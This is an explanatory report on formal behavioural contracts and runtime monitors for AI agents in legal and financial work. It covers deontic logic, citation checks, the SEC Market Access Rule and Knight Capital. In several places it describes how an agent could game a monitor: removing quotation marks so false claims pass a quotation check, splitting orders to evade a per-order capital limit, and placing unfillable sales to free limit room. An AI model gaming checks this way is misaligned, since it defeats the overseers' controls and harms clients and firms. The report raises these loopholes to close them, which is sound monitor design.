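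An assistant that keeps its contract might still misread the Act, and even a perfect encoding of the Act wouldn't prevent it from inventing a case. A law firm can write the contract without encoding much law, so it doesn't have to update the code whenever a statute changes. Most of the studies that López and Hildebrandt reviewed don't cover such changes. The firm can still use law-as-code methods to handle exceptions, broken duties and deadlines.

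### Duties, permissions and powers

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) lists the kinds of statement that a formal version of the EU's AI Act would have to express. The Act uses "shall" for obligations, "shall not" for prohibitions and usually "may" for permissions. Deontic logic, the logic of duties, can express all three with one operator, O. O p means that p is obligatory, O ¬p means that p is prohibited, and p is permitted if O ¬p is false. In standard deontic logic, O p is true if p holds in every ideal situation, where everyone does what they should. The actual situation may not be ideal, so a duty can exist while someone is breaking it.

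A legal power is the ability to change someone's rights or duties. For example, a lawyer who files a brief may start the period in which the other side must reply. Suppose a firm forbids filing without a partner's approval, and its assistant files a brief through a lawyer's account anyway. The assistant has broken the firm's rule, but the court has the brief and the reply period has begun. A formal model in which forbidden actions have no effect would give the wrong deadlines.

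The language eFLINT avoids this problem. A forbidden action in eFLINT raises a violation but still takes effect, as van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026) explain in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*. They illustrate the language with code for an auction of a watch, where bidding starts at 100 and each further raised hand adds 20. Bob raises the fifth hand, at 180. When the auctioneer ends the bidding, Bob has a duty to pay him 180. Bob violates the duty if there is "undue payment delay", and somebody outside the program has to decide whether there is.

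### Exceptions

The AI Act prohibits the police from using real-time biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places, unless the use is strictly necessary for one of several listed purposes. Defeasible logic expresses such exceptions by ranking the rules. A law firm could write these rules about sending client material to an outside expert:

```
r1: client material           => sending is forbidden
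r2: the client has consented  => sending is permitted
r3: consent was withdrawn     => sending is forbidden

r2 beats r1, and r3 beats r2
```

If the client consents on Monday and withdraws consent on Tuesday, the permission lapses without anyone editing a rule. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a new fact never removes an earlier conclusion. Cedar can't express r2 as a separate permission, because its prohibitions always override permissions.

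A monitor could enforce the same result by checking only that the client's consent is still in force. The ranking mainly helps the people who write and review the rules, because each rule can stay beside the sentence it came from. It also helps them see where a decision is missing. If nobody ranks r1 and r2, defeasible logic supports neither conclusion about material the client has agreed to share, and the contract should require the assistant to hold the material until a lawyer decides.

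### Duties that follow a breach

Some duties arise only when someone breaks another duty. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations. Lawniczak's example is Article 20 of the AI Act. High-risk AI systems must comply with the Act. If a provider has reason to think that its system doesn't comply, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

A firm might similarly forbid its assistant to leak client material and require it to report any leak to a lawyer. It should also forbid false reports, because a lawyer who believes one may alarm the client for nothing. With l for "the assistant leaks" and r for "the assistant reports a leak", a simple encoding is:

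1. O ¬l (it must not leak)
2. l → O r (if it leaks, it must report a leak)
3. O(¬l → ¬r) (it must be the case that, without a leak, it reports none)
4. l (it has leaked)

Lines 2 and 4 imply O r, so the assistant must report. Lines 1 and 3 imply O ¬r, because an ideal situation contains no leak and therefore no report. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow a duty both to do something and not to do it, so the rules become inconsistent as soon as there is a leak.

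Rewriting line 2 as O(l → r) removes the contradiction, but it also removes the duty to report. Since there are no leaks in ideal situations, "if it leaks, it reports" is true in all of them, whatever the assistant does after a real leak. "If it leaks, it deletes the logs" is obligatory for the same reason.

Dyadic deontic logic solves this with a conditional duty, O(r | l), which says that the assistant should report given that it has leaked. This duty can coexist with the duty not to report when there is no leak. Lawniczak encoded selected examples from the AI Act in this logic, and automated tools reasoned about them correctly. The third line of her formalisation of Article 20 forbids providers to correct a system that complies. She acknowledges in a footnote that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not", and that reading would remove the contradiction.

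The experiments didn't cover exceptions, beliefs, time or vague terms, all of which she found in the Act. Beliefs are also hard to monitor. Article 20 depends on what a provider considers or has reason to consider, but a monitor can only check something observable, such as whether the provider received a warning.

The contrary-to-duty problem also appears in temporal logic. A firm might combine its two rules into one formula:

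G ¬leak ∧ G(leak → F report)

After a leak, the first half of the formula is false for the rest of the session, so the monitor returns "broken" whether or not the assistant reports the leak. A test based on this formula would rate an assistant that reports its leaks no better than one that hides them. The firm should therefore give each rule its own verdict.

### Four languages for law

| Language | What it represents | How it runs | Where people have used it |
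|---|---|---|---|
| eFLINT | Facts, actions, powers and duties between parties | An interpreter updates the state after each action and reports violations | 11 systems, mostly prototypes, and one Dutch service in operation |
| LegalRuleML with defeasible deontic logic | Duties, permissions and ranked exceptions, with links to the legal text | LegalRuleML is an exchange format, so a separate reasoner has to apply the rules | Encodings of statutes, including the Australian copyright provisions described earlier |
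| Catala | Legal calculations, such as taxes and benefits, with general rules and exceptions | A compiler turns it into an ordinary program | French family benefits |
| Symboleo | Obligations and powers under a particular agreement | Each obligation or power changes state as events occur, and translators can produce blockchain programs | Mainly research examples, such as sales contracts |

Catala suits questions with a definite answer, such as how much tax someone owes. Symboleo is for agreements between parties, such as a buyer and a seller, and could track whether a delivery was late. eFLINT is the closest fit for an assistant's contract because it can check events as they happen.

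eFLINT has also had the most demanding practical test that van Binsbergen and colleagues report. Since October 2025, a data exchange in a scheme managed by the Dutch infrastructure ministry has used it to check transactions against the scheme's rules and parts of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The rules take up 1,543 lines. In the most complex of four test scenarios, a newer interpreter took 3.7 seconds, compared with 19.5 for the original. A 3.7-second wait would be acceptable before filing a brief but slow before every tool call.

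The original interpreter can pause and request a missing fact instead of assuming it is false. The faster one can't do this yet. Neither can show which rules led to a conclusion. Van Binsbergen and colleagues say that the language isn't suitable for lawyers without programming experience. The language also has no clock, so other software must signal when a deadline has passed.

### Five clauses

Suppose a firm's assistant finds cases, drafts documents and prepares them for filing. A monitor controls the tools for filing and sending, and the contract has five clauses:

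| Clause | What the monitor checks | What a lawyer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Every cited case matches a database record | Whether the case supports the sentence and is still good law |
| Quotations | The quoted words appear in the cited decision | Whether the quotation is fair in context |
| Client material | The document and its destination have the same matter number | Whether to allow an exception |
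| Jurisdiction | The document names a jurisdiction from the firm's list | Whether it is the right one |
| Deadlines | A program calculated the date and a lawyer confirmed it | Whether the program used the right rule and facts |

A "matter" is one piece of work for one client. The clause on client material can compare matter numbers on files, but this check would miss a fact disclosed without a file. For example, an assistant that works on two matters in one session could use a fact from one in a letter about the other. Giving each matter its own session, with no shared memory, prevents this more reliably than using a labeller to look for confidential facts.

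The clause also covers only what passes through the monitor. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a US Justice Department lawyer who uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform, including two under a court's protective order. The assistant's contract can't stop a lawyer from doing that in a web browser.

The list of jurisdictions should contain "England and Wales" and "Scotland", not "UK", because their laws differ. The monitor can then compare each cited court with the stated jurisdiction and require a label on foreign cases, which may persuade a judge but aren't binding. The monitor can't determine which country's law governs a dispute.

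Deadlines are the only part of this contract that needs the law written as code. Suppose the US federal rules of civil procedure give a party 14 days to respond to papers the other side posted on Friday 18 December 2026. The fourteenth day is Friday 1 January, a public holiday, so the period runs until Monday 4 January. Service by post then adds three days, so the deadline is Thursday 7 January. A program that added 17 days to the posting date would get 4 January.

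That mistake would leave the client with three fewer days, but a mistake about the facts could be worse. The three extra days don't apply if the papers were served electronically, so an assistant that treated them as posted would give the deadline as 7 January when it is 4 January. The lawyer should therefore confirm the date and method of service as well as the resulting deadline, and the confirmation should lapse if anyone changes those facts.

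### Invented citations in court

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor, it contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database listed 1,352 cases in April. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 American cases from the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

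*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Experienced lawyers have made the mistake too. Korea JoongAng Daily's *No precedent for this* describes a patent case, handled by a lawyer with 27 years of experience, in which all eight precedents in a filing were invented.

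These figures don't show what share of filings contain invented material. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on such material, so the database leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Some of the growth may also come from courts and researchers looking harder.

Legal Reader also gives a breakdown of 3,609 recorded errors by the company LawDistrict:

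| Error | Share | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 53% | Database lookup |
| Real case, wrongly described | 26% | A lawyer reads the decision |
| False quotation | 20% | Comparison with the decision's text |

Even perfect lookup and quotation checks would miss the quarter of these errors in which a real case doesn't support the claim it is cited for. The true share is probably higher, since an invented case is easier to notice than a wrong description of a real one.

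A legal assistant that uses a legal database still needs these checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in AI research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering.

### Working the citation clause

A first version of the clause might require every citation in a document to return a result from a case-law database. Hicks describes a free service from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. Software can use the service to check a whole brief, but the version on the project's website looks up only the first citation in a pasted passage.

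AI systems sometimes attach an invented name to the citation of a real, unrelated case, so the monitor has to compare the name, court and year as well as look up the citation. A real decision may also be missing from the database. If the search finds nothing, the monitor should hold the document until a lawyer obtains a copy of the decision from the court or another reliable source.

The database can also be wrong. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers over cases that ChatGPT had invented, and attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his decision. UNC Law Library reports that the two main commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, initially added the full text of the case and linked its citations. Within days, they replaced the text with an image and added warnings. The monitor should accept only a record of the decision itself, since a mention in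 another decision doesn't prove that a case exists.

Citations are safer if the assistant only selects a database record and ordinary software inserts the name and number. The monitor still needs to search the remaining text for case names, because the assistant could write "as the court held in *Varghese*" without selecting a record.

Software can handle quotations the same way, by copying the words from the decision. But lawyers often shorten quotations, and a program that accepts any omission marked with dots would accept "the court did ... find the defendant liable" from a decision that says "did not find". A lawyer should therefore check every shortened quotation against the full sentence.

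Another loophole is to delete the quotation marks. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a lawyer used generative AI to revise a brief, and the other side found invented quotations and legal claims in it. According to the judge (Will, 2026), the corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false claims. It still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea.

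This citation would pass both automatic checks because the case exists and, without quotation marks, there is no quoted text to check. An assistant that revises a draft until it passes the monitor could easily make the same change, since deleting the quotation marks is the simplest way to satisfy the quotation clause.

Whether a case supports a sentence is therefore a referral rule. The contract can require a lawyer's decision about each citation before the assistant files the document:

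G(file → found(i) ∧ match(i) ∧ (¬changed(i) S read(i))), for every citation i in the document

`found(i)` means the case matches a record of the actual decision, and `match(i)` means any quotations from it are accurate. `read(i)` means that a named lawyer has recorded that she read the decision, that it supports this sentence, and that it is still good law on this point. `changed(i)` becomes true if anyone edits the sentence or new information about the case arrives. Removing quotation marks counts as an edit, so the *Leiske* correction would have needed a new approval.

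Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treated the case. A monitor can read the citator's warning, but a lawyer has to interpret it, because a higher court may have rejected only one part of the decision. The firm should run the citator again on the day of filing. Commercial citators require a subscription, but Hicks says the Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it against examples prepared with more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

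A lawyer who spends ten minutes on each of 40 citations will need almost seven hours to comply with the clause. A language model could point out the citations that look weakest so that she reads those first, but its approval shouldn't replace hers. The clause also covers only the cases in the document. Hicks cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A lawyer has to know the client's case to find those mistakes.

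### What lawyers have to verify

Courts generally let lawyers use AI but hold them responsible for the result. In Delaware, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a legitimate case for changing it. In July 2026, Will wrote that this duty is "nondelegable" and ordered the signing partner and his firm to explain why she shouldn't sanction them.

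Her final ruling came on 13 November. According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), the court fined the partner $2,500, which he had to pay himself. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Lawyers may still delegate this check, but when a lawyer knowingly puts AI-generated text into a draft, whoever signs it must ensure that someone has reviewed the authorities and that those authorities support the claims. The court rejected the argument that it was enough for the cases to be real.

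Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026, and they now require verification that the authorities identified in a filing "exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library reports. A firm could read "accurately cited" as covering only names, numbers and quotations. The Delaware ruling is a safer basis for a contract because it explicitly requires the case to support the claim. In England, the High Court held in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

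The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, says that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. This allows automatic checks, but a lawyer must still judge whether they are enough. The opinion also requires a lawyer to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into an AI tool that learns from user input. The client-material clause could enforce this by requiring a record of consent before the assistant sends anything to such a tool.

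Will didn't sanction the firm, Richards, Layton & Finger. It had barred unapproved AI tools in 2023, and since July 2025 its policy had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. By January 2026, more than 200 employees had completed its ethics training. The partner chaired its AI subcommittee and had used a tool he was piloting, which the firm hadn't approved for general use. A contract attached only to the firm's approved assistant wouldn't have covered his draft. To catch it, the firm would have had to run the citation clause on every document before filing, no matter who or what wrote it.

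## A contract for a financial agent

Most formal languages in finance describe products or reports. They specify, for example, what a bond pays or which facts about a trade a bank must send to its regulator. A contract for a trading agent needs different rules because it limits what the agent may do, but it can still use these languages' exact definitions of amounts, dates and events.

### Describing products and reports

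In 2000, Simon Peyton Jones, Jean-Marc Eber and Julian Seward proposed a language that builds complicated financial products from about ten small parts, called combinators. In a slightly simplified notation, the right to receive £100 on a given date is:

```
when (at date) (scale 100 (one GBP))
```

Here `one GBP` is the right to receive one pound now, `scale` multiplies it and `when` delays it. Other combinators join two products or let the holder choose between them. Each combinator has its own valuation rule, so a bank can value the whole product. The description does not specify whether the bank's agent may buy the product.

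ACTUS, an open standard, sorts financial products into a few dozen types and defines how to calculate the payments for each. The Common Domain Model, which several trade associations developed, represents trades and the events that change them, such as an early termination. Digital Regulatory Reporting builds on that model and turns reporting rules into code, so that two banks with the same trade send the same report.

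Researchers at the bank ING tried a similar approach on EU rules for reporting short-term loans in the money market. In *Solving Financial Regulatory Compliance Using Software Contracts*, Al Haider, Thilakarathne and Bosman (2019) wrote part of the rules in a restricted English that lawyers and programmers can both read, and then as executable checks. The checks can show which condition a report fails and generate valid sample reports for testing. But the checks would accept an accurate report of a trade that the agent had no authority to make.

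A trading contract needs the definitions behind these languages because ordinary financial words are ambiguous. July's interest on a $10 million loan at 5% is $43,056 if the bank counts 31 days in a 360-day year, but $41,667 if it treats every month as 30 days. A rule that blocks interest payments above $42,000 would stop the first and allow the second. The "size" of a $100 million interest-rate swap is also ambiguous, because the two parties exchange interest on $100 million but never the $100 million itself, and often neither pays anything at the start. A "trade" could mean an order the agent has entered, one that has partly executed, or one for which the money has changed hands.

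### The Market Access Rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, already requires American brokers that trade directly on an exchange to check their orders automatically. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that some brokers had let customers send orders under the broker's identifier without any checks. A faulty algorithm that sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would enter $720 million of orders in two minutes.

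The broker's controls must reject any order that would take a customer's total, or the broker's own, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. These checks must happen before the order reaches the exchange. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that sending an order and immediately cancelling it isn't enough.

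A monitor can apply these checks using the order's fields and a few stored numbers. It can't determine whether the limits are "appropriate" or the controls "reasonably designed", which the rule also requires. The staff expect the broker to use its business judgement and be able to show why it chose each limit, so the percentages below are only illustrations.

Price and size need separate checks. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders cost $4,000, so no limit on an order's value would catch the mistake, but a comparison with the current market price would.

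The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits. The SEC is concerned that a customer who controlled them would be policing itself. For the same reason, a trading agent should have no tool for changing its own limits. The broker may use another company's software if that company is independent of the customer, but it has to test the software itself, because SEC staff don't let it rely on the supplier's assurances.

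### Splitting an order

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) gives this example of a policy for a trading agent: "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Suppose the firm has $5 million available. The obvious translation only checks that each order is no more than $500,000. The agent can then send eleven orders of $490,000, which all pass and total $5.39 million, more than the firm has.

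The sentence has at least two other readings:

| What must stay within 10% | Limit on the second order | Orders of $490,000 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each order, compared with the day's starting capital | $500,000 | All eleven |
| Each order, compared with capital not yet committed | $451,000 | One |
| All the day's orders together | $10,000 | One |

Under the second reading, the agent could keep sending smaller and smaller orders without ever committing the full $5 million. Under the third, it would have to stop almost at once.

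A firm that wants the first reading also needs a limit on the total. Let K be the firm's capital, v the value of the new order, and C the combined value of the orders the agent has already entered and not cancelled. The monitor sends the order only if

v ≤ 0.1 × K and C + v ≤ K

Ten orders of $490,000 now pass, for a total of $4.9 million. The eleventh would raise the total to $5.39 million, so the monitor rejects it. ContrAgent has no running total of this kind, but Cedar can do the addition if the order system supplies C.

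The monitor has to check an order and add it to C in a single step. Suppose nine orders have passed, so that C is $4.41 million, and the agent sends two more at the same time. If the monitor reads C for both checks before adding either order, it calculates a total of $4.9 million each time and passes both, so the firm has again committed $5.39 million.

Keeping one current total is harder when several agents trade on several exchanges. The SEC lets a broker divide the limit instead, for example by splitting $1 million into $200,000 for each of five exchanges. The broker may not transfer one exchange's unused share to another, so an agent might have to stop trading on one exchange while most of the overall limit is unused.

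C counts orders when the agent enters them, because the SEC considers that counting them only when they execute would be too late in a fast market. A broker may count only part of an order's value if a reasonable model shows that many such orders never execute, but the model can be wrong in a crisis. Suppose a fifth of the agent's orders usually execute, so the monitor counts each $490,000 order as $98,000. It would then allow 51 orders, worth $24.99 million. If they are all offers to buy slightly below the current price, a sudden fall in the market could execute them all.

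### When the limit blocks a hedge

A limit on the total can also prevent the agent from reducing risk. Suppose it has bought $4.9 million of bank shares when bad news about banks arrives. To hedge, it tries to sell short $450,000 of a fund that holds bank shares, selling borrowed shares of the fund in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. If the bank shares and the fund both fell by 10%, the hedge would reduce the loss from $490,000 to $445,000. But the monitor adds the order to C, gets $5.35 million and blocks the order.

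A monitor that counts sales like purchases would stop the agent from selling the bank shares it owns. The firm can fix this by exempting any order that sells no more shares than the account holds, after subtracting shares in open sale orders. C should fall only when the sale executes. Otherwise, the agent could offer shares at a price nobody accepts and use the freed room under the limit for new purchases.

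Hedges in other securities are harder to exempt, because someone has to judge whether the two positions offset each other. If the monitor just subtracted short positions from long ones, $5 million of bank shares and a $5 million short position in technology shares would count as zero, though the firm could lose money on both. Having the monitor refer such hedges to the firm's risk managers is safer. The SEC's staff allow a broker to change a limit after that limit has blocked an order, if the change is appropriate and the broker records its reasons.

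The agent could also hedge with futures. According to the staff, only orders in securities on exchanges and similar trading systems have to count towards the limit, so the monitor could let through a futures hedge, but also a futures bet that doubles the firm's risk. The staff expect the broker to consider its trading in all markets when it sets the limit, but an agent that can trade futures should have a separate limit for them.

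### How current the capital figure must be

If the firm loses $1 million in the morning and the monitor still uses $5 million for K, a $500,000 order is 12.5% of the firm's remaining capital. The limit on the total is also $1 million too high.

The Market Access Rule works with preset limits, which the SEC expects brokers to monitor and adjust promptly. It doesn't set a maximum age for the capital figure, but a limit stated as a percentage of available capital depends on that figure being correct each time an order arrives. The contract should therefore require a time stamp on K and block new purchases if the figure is more than, say, five minutes old. It should still allow sales of shares the firm already owns.

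### Knight Capital's controls

The broker Knight Capital had several controls in place on 1 August 2012, when a software fault left it with billions of dollars of unwanted positions in 45 minutes. It eventually lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The Market Access Rule predates this loss, although Rashie presents it as a response. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its first requirements by July 2011 and the rest by the end of November 2011.

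Knight's order router divided each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. A technician forgot to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that switched it on. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the old function that counted executed shares, so the function no longer stopped when a parent order was complete. It kept sending child orders and turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million executions.

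| Control | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on customers' orders | They took place before the router, where the fault was |
| A cap on prices more than 9.5% from the best quote | It didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, as these did |
| A $2 million limit on the account that collected unmatched positions | Exceeding it didn't stop any orders |
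| A risk monitor called PMON | It showed positions only after execution, relied on staff to know the limits and fell behind under heavy trading |
| 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |

A monitor that reads only an agent's tool calls has the same weakness as Knight's checks on customers' orders. If the agent asks to buy 1,000 shares and the router buys them 10,000 times, the trace contains one compliant order. The firm also needs a check where orders leave for the exchange. For each parent order, the shares already executed plus those in open child orders must not exceed the shares requested. Knight did not adequately compare the orders entering the router with those leaving it. If an order breaks this rule, the monitor should also disconnect the router. Knight's staff had no guidance on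 when to do this, and while looking for the fault they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly.

Knight's positions also show the danger of subtracting short positions from long ones. It had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. The difference was only $350 million, less than the firm went on to lose.

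Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them sufficient. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A firm could easily review a behavioural contract the same way, testing every clause without looking for faults that no clause covers.

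Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally quoted prices from leftover test data. The firm changed the system responsible but didn't do a broader review of whether its controls could prevent erroneous orders. After the larger loss, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### Proving each order in Lean

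Rashie proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, a system that would require a mathematical proof before every action. It uses Lean 4, a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks the proofs.

First, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, translates the firm's written policies into Lean. When the agent proposes a trade, other software intercepts the call and adds current facts such as available capital. It then turns the policy and these facts into a statement to prove, for instance that 490,000 is at most a tenth of 5,000,000. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the order goes to the market. Otherwise, the system blocks it and records the error.

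The proof covers only the formula and the numbers in it. It doesn't show that Aristotle chose the right reading of the 10% rule, that the capital figure is current or that the formula counts earlier orders. The value of the order may also be uncertain. Rashie's sample order is for 50,000 Apple shares at the market price, so the call contains no price, and the software would have to estimate one before anything could be proved.

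Rashie acknowledges that the translation is the system's main weakness and suggests linking each financial term to a fixed Lean symbol, though a symbol can still have the wrong definition. Rashie also proposes running the system in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and claims this would contain the damage if an attacker corrupted the translation. But the sandbox can't contain approved orders once the system sends them to the market.

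According to Rashie, the protocol "directly" satisfies the Market Access Rule and would make a firm "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". No experiment in the paper supports these claims. The paper leaves measuring how accurately Aristotle translates policies to the first phase of the proposed rollout. The claimed speed of about 5 microseconds per check comes from AWS's tests of Cedar, which timed a model written in Lean as it evaluated access requests. Proving a new statement about a trade may take longer than running such a program.

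Rashie also argues that a filter that stops 99.9% of forbidden trades would fail the rule's test of "exclusive control". But that test concerns who can operate and change the controls, not how often they succeed, and the rule requires only that the controls be reasonably designed. An exact check is still better for a numerical limit, because comparing two numbers doesn't require a language model's estimate.

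But an ordinary program can do an exact check without a theorem prover. Testing v ≤ 0.1 × K and C + v ≤ K takes one multiplication, one addition and two comparisons. If the program uses the same formula and numbers as the Lean version, it reaches the same answer, and any mistake in the inputs affects both.

A theorem prover would be more useful before deployment, to prove that the monitor's code keeps C at or below K for every possible sequence of orders. The argument resembles Hoare's proof about division. C starts at zero, the monitor accepts an order only if C + v ≤ K, and cancellations only reduce C, so C ≤ K is an invariant as long as K never falls. If K drops from $5 million to $4 million while C is $4.9 million, the firm exceeds its limit without a new order. Developers who attempted the proof would discover this case and have to decide whether the agent should cancel open orders,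 sell shares or alert someone.

### Duties to the customer

Brokers also have duties that no numerical limit can express. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker that recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must act in that customer's best interest. Suppose two funds track the same share index, but one charges 0.05% a year and the other 0.65%. The second costs $600 more each year on a $100,000 investment, yet an order for it can satisfy every limit on capital, price and size.

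A contract can enforce part of this duty. It can require the agent to load the customer's profile and compare the fees of similar funds before it recommends one, and to refer the case to an adviser if it prefers the more expensive fund. The adviser still has to make the decision, because there may be a good reason to choose the more expensive fund. For example, a customer who already owns that fund might owe a lot of tax if she sold it.

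Trades that each look reasonable can also harm a customer when added together. At $50 per trade, 40 trades a year cost $2,000, which is a fifth of a $10,000 account. A limit on yearly costs would prevent the worst cases, but an agent could stay within it and still trade more than the customer needs. An agent could also fail a customer by not trading, for example if the broker has agreed to manage her savings and the agent leaves them in a single company's shares.

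The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) bases its expectations for AI on the Consumer Duty, which concerns the outcomes customers get. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that the FCA cites as an example of good practice. The firm keeps a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable, and its chatbot uses them to flag people who may need a human adviser. A labeller can look for these signs, but it can't determine whether the customer ends up with a good outcome. Since August 2026, the FCA has offered its rulebook in machine-readable form, which helps a program find the relevant text, though somebody still has to interpret it.

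### Current guidance on agents

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in its annual report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a FINRA executive, warns of agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or make decisions that are hard to trace. He also reports that brokers are starting to explore agents that execute trades. His article creates no new requirements, and FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, has said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI" (IT Brew, *How FINRA is using AI*). A broker therefore has to supervise an agent's trades under the existing rules, whether or not it uses a behavioural contract.

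American banks have less specific guidance. Since 2011, they had relied on the regulators' guidance on model risk, the danger of basing decisions on a faulty or misused model. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that three federal regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. Rashie's claim that Lean-Agent satisfies the 2011 guidance is therefore out of date.

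The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). It isn't binding even for the models it covers. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one regulator as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". But banks' general risk-management obligations still apply to agents, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. The regulators also said they planned to seek public comment on banks' use of AI.

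The Financial Stability Board, an international body that makes recommendations to financial regulators, published final guidance in October 2026 that is closer to a behavioural contract. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the board asks financial firms to specify when an agent needs human approval, based on the risk of each use. The board also dropped a draft suggestion that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

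A firm could write such a condition into the trading contract, for example by requiring a person's approval for any order that would raise C above 80% of K. With $5 million of capital, the agent could send eight orders of $490,000 on its own, but the ninth would need approval.

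## Testing, enforcing and updating a contract

A monitor enforces a faulty contract as strictly as a good one, so developers should test the contract before they let it block anything. They can first check the rules alone, then run the contract on example sessions and old logs.

### Can any session comply?

ContrAgent, the monitor by Xiao and colleagues, checks whether at least one trace satisfies each contract. This check can miss contradictory guarantees, because a trace that violates the assumption also satisfies an assume-guarantee contract. Suppose a contract assumes that the allergy service works and, through a drafting error, requires the assistant both to send a summary and to send none. A session in which the service is down satisfies this contract, so the contract passes the check. Developers should instead search for a trace in which the assumption and the guarantee both hold,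 as ContrAgent does when it tests its whole library.

The trace may also depend on people the agent can't control. For example, a session may end with the customer's confirmation, which the agent can't force, so the contract should only require the agent to request it.

A task may have a compliant route that no agent finds. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight models up to four times each on 648 tasks. In 86% of the analysable tasks, at least one run finished the job without a violation. No run finished another 54 tasks, and in the remaining 35, every run that finished broke a rule. Developers who find tasks like those 35 in their own tests should check whether the rules leave any way to do the job.

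### Does each rule ever apply?

A rule of the form "if X happens, do Y" holds in every session where X never happens. Sometimes another rule prevents X. If one rule requires two approvals for payments above £50,000 and another forbids all payments above £10,000, the first will never apply. Developers can detect such a rule by having a solver check whether any session can trigger it while complying with all the others.

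A solver can't detect a wrong tool name. If the contract refers to `pay_invoice` but the tool's name is `payInvoice`, the rule never applies and the monitor lets every payment through without an error. The mistake shows up in real sessions, where an agent might make 3,000 payments in a month without triggering the payment rule once because the rule is not connected to the tool.

### Do the rules conflict?

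Suppose a patient's prescription changes at 11 p.m. and the hospital has three rules:

- A: The assistant must tell the ward about the change before the session ends.
- B: It may not tell the ward until a pharmacist has checked the change.
- C: It may not contact a pharmacist at night, and no pharmacist checks a change without being contacted.

The assistant can comply with any two of these rules, but not all three. It can stay silent if A is removed, tell the ward immediately if B is removed, or contact a pharmacist and then the ward if C is removed. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (2022) defines such a set as a minimal unsatisfiable core, meaning that no trace satisfies all the rules, but removing any one of them makes the rest satisfiable. If the hospital has 60 rules, finding the core narrows the search to the three that somebody has to reconsider.

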